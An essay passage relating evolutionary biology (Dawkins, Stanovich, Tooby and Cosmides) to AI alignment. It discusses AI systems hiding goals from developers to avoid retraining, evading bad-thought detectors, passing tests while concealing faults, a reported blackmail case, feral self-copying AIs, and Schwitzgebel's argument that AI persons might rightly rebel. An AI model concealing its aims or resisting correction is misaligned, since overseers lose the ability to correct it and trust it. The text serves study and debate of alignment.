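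The engineers on Earth resemble AI developers in one way. They follow a procedure that produces a working machine without knowing how the machine will reach its decisions, and *AGI Ruin* says that developers have no idea what goes on inside a network's "giant inscrutable matrices". But AI developers also choose what to train the network for, whereas in the story the Andromedans chose the machine's purpose. The story would be a better warning about AI if the computer had acted against its designers' intentions, for example by seizing power to collect more books when the Andromedans had meant to give Earth a library.

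### A brain that wants its genes to survive

The trend Dawkins described, in which brains grow more independent of genes, is misleading for the opposite reason. He presented it as emancipation, but in its final stage the brain still has a single instruction, to keep the genes alive. An AI developer would consider it a success if a system made every decision itself and still pursued its makers' goals.

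In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argued that a creature whose only goal was to spread its genes was possible in principle. Grandmothers of such a species would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they used up more than they contributed. But evolution couldn't replace all the old rewards at once, so brains that had learned to plan made plans to get those rewards.

A brain can come to understand its genes' interest without adopting it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a training goal can enter a system. Training can make it the system's own goal, or the system can learn about it as it learns any other fact. Humans learned about natural selection in the second way. Darwin and Hamilton worked out what it favours, but hardly any of their readers began to want it. Dawkins's trend towards more capable brains therefore need not end with the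 single instruction to do whatever best preserves the genes, and an AI that understands exactly what its developers want may still pursue a different goal.

### Changing sides

Earlier writers mostly sided with the organism against the genes that built it. Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* with a call to rebel, Stanovich titled his book *The Robot's Rebellion*, and Williams saw "every reason" to rebel. Writers on AI side with the humans who build the machine, and when they use the word "rebellion" they mean a catastrophe.

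In 2007, after describing in *Thou Art Godshatter* how evolution's single goal had produced a thousand desires, Yudkowsky wrote: "And this is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so." In 2022 he cited the same history as a warning. The two judgements are consistent because genes can't be unhappy. Nobody is hurt when the surgeon's alleles become rarer, but an AI that defied its developers might hurt a great many people. If the AI could be happy or miserable too, its welfare would also count, and it would be harder to choose between its interests and those of people.

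The change of sides affects what the older books can teach about AI. Stanovich showed people how to examine the goals their genes gave them, and hoped they would replace the bad ones. A developer who read him as describing how machines behave would find a list of ways to lose control of them. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with an imaginary AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. A human asks why something so clever can't see that this is silly, and the AI could ask in return why the human is "trapped" in loving a daughter. Pinker took much the same position when he said his genes could jump in the lake.

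### What developers have that genes lack

Genes can't foresee anything, look inside a brain or correct an animal during its life. AI developers can do all three to some extent, and their critics and defenders disagree about how much this matters.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution could not punish our ancestors for liking ice cream, because there wasn't any, but that developers can use foresight to penalise a system for unwanted behaviour. If they suspect that it has learned to seek red things rather than doors, they can paint some doors blue before they release it. This weakens the claim that stand-in rewards fail in new conditions, at least for conditions somebody has thought of.

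But foresight helps developers least where a mistake would do the most harm. *AGI Ruin* argues that they can't safely rehearse the moment when a system can actually overpower them. They could test a harmless imitation, but they would have to predict every serious problem that will appear later, and a fix that works on the imitation might fail on the real system. Hubinger and colleagues add that the number of simpler alternative goals developers have to rule out grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended goal.

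Developers, unlike genes, have intentions, so they can also fail by scoring the wrong thing. For example, they may want good answers but reward answers that people like. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between what developers want and what they score *outer alignment*, and the match between the score and the system's own goal *inner alignment*. Only inner alignment can fail in natural selection, because there is no intention behind it that could differ from what it selects for.

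*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training is less like raw natural selection than the book supposes. Breeders keep the animals they like, and over many generations they turned wolves into sheepdogs that work with people. This comparison is fairer and more hopeful, but some of the problem of unintended results remains. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Sheepdogs are also less intelligent than their breeders, so the comparison offers little evidence about systems that outthink their developers.

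Inspection could make an even bigger difference. If developers could read a system's goals, it would gain nothing by pretending to share theirs. They can already read every number in a network, but they can't tell from this what the numbers do. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs. *AGI Ruin* warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. Developers who used an imperfect detector only to check a system, and not to train it, would still have information that genes never had.

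The third advantage is correction during the system's life. "Natural selection cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation," Tooby and Cosmides wrote, in a passage that the LessWrong Wiki quotes. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that made the mistake. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), points out that the animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning, and that what they learned is lost when they die. He concludes that human abilities took off for reasons peculiar to evolution. If he is right, the speed with which people outran natural selection is poor evidence that AI systems will outrun their training, and the claim that ability widens the gap loses much of its support.

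In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had already argued that critics who stress such differences are ignoring the only case in which an outer process of selection has produced a general intelligence, and that the intended goal was lost in that case. One case proves that this can happen, but it can't show how often, particularly when the new process differs from the old one in ways that plausibly matter. A reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* is more moderate. It argues that calling fitness evolution's "objective" is sloppy shorthand, but that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy for a failure of inner alignment.

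Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the differences at more length in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* and don't find them reassuring. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution had to build brains from a short description. A simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them really care about their friends. Gradient descent works on billions of numbers and can store an enormous variety of friendly remarks, so the simple solution is less necessary. They argue that this larger capacity makes it easier to teach a system how to behave, but that it also makes it harder to know whether the system cares.

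The same narrow channel helps to explain why people don't pursue fitness. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, early humans couldn't discover DNA by observation, so the genome would have had to contain a model of it, which would have taken a lot of resources. An AI that learns from human writing can find out a great deal about what people value. Tooby and Cosmides's argument that no animal can perceive fitness therefore doesn't carry over to AI, and this is probably the most important difference between the two cases. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, on the supplement's page about human training data, that learning the word "kindness" isn't the same as aiming at kindness. They are right, but a system that has the concept could at least acquire the aim, whereas early humans couldn't aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it.

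Developers can also correct only the faults they can see. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that AI systems are helpful to most users most of the time. They reply that a system with stranger motives would behave just as well in ordinary cases, and point to bad behavior in unusual cases, such as blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Developers can train against blackmail once they have seen it, but a system that knows they will retrain it if they dislike what they see has a reason to hide its goals. A fox has no such reason to hide its appetites from natural selection, which will never change them while it lives.

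## How the ideas reached writers on AI

Anyone who knows about natural selection and contraception could work out that people don't aim to spread their genes. The close similarities between the older books and later warnings about AI therefore don't prove that the warnings came from the books. Citations are better evidence, although they show only the influences a writer noticed and chose to mention.

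### Who cited whom

In his 2007 essay on adaptation-executers, Yudkowsky cites Tooby and Cosmides for the idea. It did not include a call to rebel against genes.

The influence is harder to trace in the 2019 paper that applied the biology to trained AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues cite nobody for their example of people who decide against having children. None of the 35 entries in their reference list is by Dawkins, Dennett, Stanovich, or Tooby and Cosmides.

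The list does include a page by Yudkowsky called "Optimization daemons". "Daemon" was an earlier name for a planner that arises inside a system while an outer process searches for good designs. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term because it came from discussions about humans and evolution, and made people picture AI systems as too human. So people who wrote about AI were already using the evolutionary example. Yudkowsky wrote both the page on daemons and the essay that cites Tooby and Cosmides, so their work may well have reached the 2019 paper through him, but the citations don't prove it.

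They give even less evidence that writers on AI got the ideas from Dawkins's call to rebel, Dennett's sleeper or Stanovich's book. These may still have had some influence on them. *The Selfish Gene* had been famous for over forty years by 2019, and many people know its main ideas without having read it.

The idea that a stand-in for a goal can fail also has sources outside biology. Hubinger and colleagues cite a paper on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the legend of King Midas, who lost the people he loved because of his wish for gold, and the practice of judging scientists by how many papers they publish. A dean who rewards publications may get more papers but no more discoveries, and people can understand why without knowing about genes. Biology was more useful for the claim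 that a process without intentions can produce a creature with intentions.

### An AI that judges its own goals

The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen built openly on Stanovich in "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (2024). Stanovich summarised their argument in the Beautiful Minds interview. It starts from strong evaluation, in which people judge their desires by other desires, and runs roughly as follows:

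1. Human-like intelligence requires the ability to judge one's own goals.
2. A truly human-like AI would therefore have this ability.
3. Anyone with this ability can make "existential choices", which change what they most deeply value.
4. Their values after such a choice may be very different from their values before it.
5. A human-like AI might therefore abandon the values its developers gave it.

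A banker who becomes a nun has made a choice of this kind. She now wants something else, so her new life isn't a better way to get what she wanted as a banker.

Stanovich called this a frightening implication of his book. He first said that a human-like AI would necessarily carry the *risk* of such choices, but two sentences later he said that it "will necessarily entail value misalignment". Blackman also states Tubert and Tiehen's conclusion strongly in *Existentialist Risk*, the introduction to a podcast with them. He says they think it is impossible to align an AI with general intelligence, because it would be free to reject the values it was given.

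The premises support only the weaker conclusion. Most bankers could enter a convent, but hardly any do. Someone who examines a goal may also decide to keep it, as Stanovich's smoker might.

A small risk can still become a large one if there are enough AI systems. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning its original values in a given year. If 1,000 of them choose independently, the chance that at least one does so is

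1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

But copies of the same program may reason in the same way. If they always reach the same decision, the chance that any of them changes stays at 1 in 1,000, but if one changes, they all do. Both calculations depend on an invented figure, and the argument gives no way to estimate the real one. Still, if its premises are true, developers can't *guarantee* that a human-like AI will keep its values, and perhaps "impossible" should mean only that here.

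The misalignment in Stanovich's summary is also between an agent's old values and its new ones, and this kind of misalignment isn't always bad for other people. A tobacco company might train an AI to play down the dangers of smoking, and the AI might think about this and decide to tell the truth. It would no longer have the goals its developers intended, but most people would be glad.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Müller and Cannon discuss the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, a system could design better bridges than any engineer without ever evaluating whether bridges are worth caring about. It would still need to drop plans that weren't working, but it could judge those plans by whether they led to good bridges. Tubert and Tiehen could reply that such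 a system isn't *human-like*. That would preserve their premise, but their conclusion would then not apply to many powerful systems developers might build.

Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that if an AI is a person, with moral standing like a human's, developers should not design it to be reliably safe and aligned. In his view, a person with proper self-respect should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel. Dawkins urged his readers to defy their genes, and Schwitzgebel's argument puts the AI in a similar position. But the argument applies only to an AI that has this moral standing, for example because it can feel joy and suffering. An AI's ability to judge its own goals doesn't prove that it has such standing.

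### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks also warned that AI systems might turn against people, but he feared that they would do what selection favours. An AI that spread at people's expense would be more like a man with fifteen children than like the surgeon on the pill. Even if it defied its developers, it would not be rebelling against the process that selected it.

*The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, quotes Samuel Butler's 1863 article "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler predicted there that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

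Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, and that because it tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish. He defined natural selection by the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. These conditions do not require DNA, so computer programs can meet them.

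Hendrycks illustrated the argument with a story about competing companies. One tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second AI has more options, so it earns more, and other companies copy it. A company stops checking its AI's work after a year of good advertisements, and later lets the AI use bank accounts and hire and fire staff. Companies that refuse to hand over this much control lose business to those that agree.

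Evolution of this kind could be fast, because Hendrycks expected AI systems eventually to modify themselves up to thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 changes an hour, an 80-year human lifetime would contain

1,000 × 24 × 365 × 80 ≈ 700 million

rounds of change, compared with about three human generations. But selection also needs time to find out which changes work. If an advertising campaign takes a month to succeed or fail, rewriting the program 1,000 times an hour won't reveal any sooner which version sells more.

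*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps engineers build cleverer systems that are harder to understand counts as selfish, whatever its motives. Dawkins's selfish genes, by contrast, gain at the expense of rival alleles. Boudry and Friederich give the example of cocker spaniels, whose genes spread because people find the dogs cute. Those genes are selfish in Dawkins's sense but don't harm the dogs' owners.

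### Wild animals and domesticated ones

Boudry and Friederich had a direct link with the earlier writers. They cite Dawkins and Dennett, and thank Dennett for discussing the paper with them in November 2023, a few months before his death. They also thank Blackmore and Pinker for comments.

They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think this tells us little about what kind of AI will result. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and they compare cases on several scales:

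| Feature | Most Darwinian | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Where new versions come from | Undirected mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely engineers who can partly predict the results |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What decides which versions multiply | Unplanned differences in survival and reproduction | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

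The last row matters most to their argument. Many breeds of dog are gentle and obedient because breeders bred from such animals and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but it did not make these dogs ruthless. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His first premise is plausible if the term includes selection by people, but his second is plausible only for blind selection.

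This objection is a good one. A made-up example shows how much depends on what people reward and punish. Two AI products start with equal numbers of users. The one that obeys the law grows by 5 per cent a month, and the one that bends it grows by 8 per cent. After two years the rule-bender has

(1.08 ÷ 1.05)²⁴ ≈ 2

times as many users. Now suppose that regulators shut down 10 per cent of its copies every month, and each closure loses its users. Its monthly growth factor falls to 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972, and after two years it has only (0.972 ÷ 1.05)²⁴ ≈ 0.16 times as many users as its rival. Shutting down just 3 per cent a month would be enough to remove its advantage, but the regulators have to be able to tell which copies are breaking the law.

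Boudry and Friederich point out that competition made flying safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. But plane crashes are widely publicized, while an AI that misleads its users without their noticing may keep attracting more of them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are harder to regulate than aircraft because they are harder to understand and have many more uses. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though they acknowledge that breeders also had accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

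Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might choose the AI systems that are best at killing. These systems would still be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people would control which of them got copied.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument risks being circular, because an AI that deceives people to protect itself must already be selfish. That is a fair objection to the claim that *selection* makes AI systems selfish, but an AI could have a reason to deceive without valuing its own survival for its own sake. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the system pretends to want corner A so that it can reach corner B more often later.

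They add that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up gradually over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it. Weeds offer a possible model of how it could. Rice farmers pulled up barnyard grass by hand for centuries, and the plants they missed tended to be those that looked like rice. Some barnyard grass is now very hard to tell from rice. The farmers had foresight, but they unintentionally selected for a better disguise. Unlike AI developers, they didn't control how the weed reproduced. Still, developers who discard every system that fails a test will keep any that pass by concealing a fault.

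Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human control. Selection could then make them dangerously selfish. Copying alone would not be enough. Most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so they don't evolve.

In May 2026, Boudry restated the argument in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, in response to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three researchers distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without human control. They also warn that AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. This is believable because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics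 without any intelligence. Boudry welcomed the attention to evolution, but thought the world was further from an ecosystem scenario than the three researchers suggested.

He and Friederich had gone further in *The Selfish Machine*, tentatively suggesting that blind selection may matter less as intelligence grows. One of their examples was the sharp fall in birth and death rates in rich countries, which they thought had weakened natural selection's effect on people. The evidence from family size makes this doubtful, since inherited differences may matter more when couples can choose how many children to have. A very intelligent AI might plan its successors carefully, but if some AI systems made more copies of themselves than others, selection among them could continue.

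### Doubting a value because of its origin

Evolution might also affect AI through arguments about whether human values deserve trust. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) studies *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which treat a value's evolutionary origin as a reason to doubt it, as Singer's remark about intuitions does. Dale and Saad explain the idea with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that the belief came from the pill should stop relying on it but shouldn't conclude that it is false, and one species of baobab is native to Australia. In these arguments, natural selection resembles the pill because it favours beliefs that help people reproduce, whether or not they are true.

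Philosophers had debated these debunking arguments for two decades, but Dale and Saad found no discussion of them in the literature on aligning AI. They argue that this gap matters to developers. If all human values are unreliable, it isn't clear which values an AI should have. If only some are unreliable, such as a bias towards one's own group, developers may have to remove those. An AI might also come across a debunking argument by itself and change its values after its developers have finished testing it.

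That possibility gives a particular reason why an AI might reject its values, which Tubert and Tiehen's argument lacked as Stanovich reported it. An AI wouldn't need to have evolved to be moved by such an argument. If it had learned its values from people, it could ask whether those people's values were reliable. It could also notice that its developers might have chosen some of its values because they were profitable.

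Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding debunking arguments from the AI. It could probably find them on the internet or work them out, and if it discovered that somebody had hidden them, it might take that as a sign that the arguments were good. Training it to accept only some debunking arguments is also risky. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice came from tribal feeling might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.
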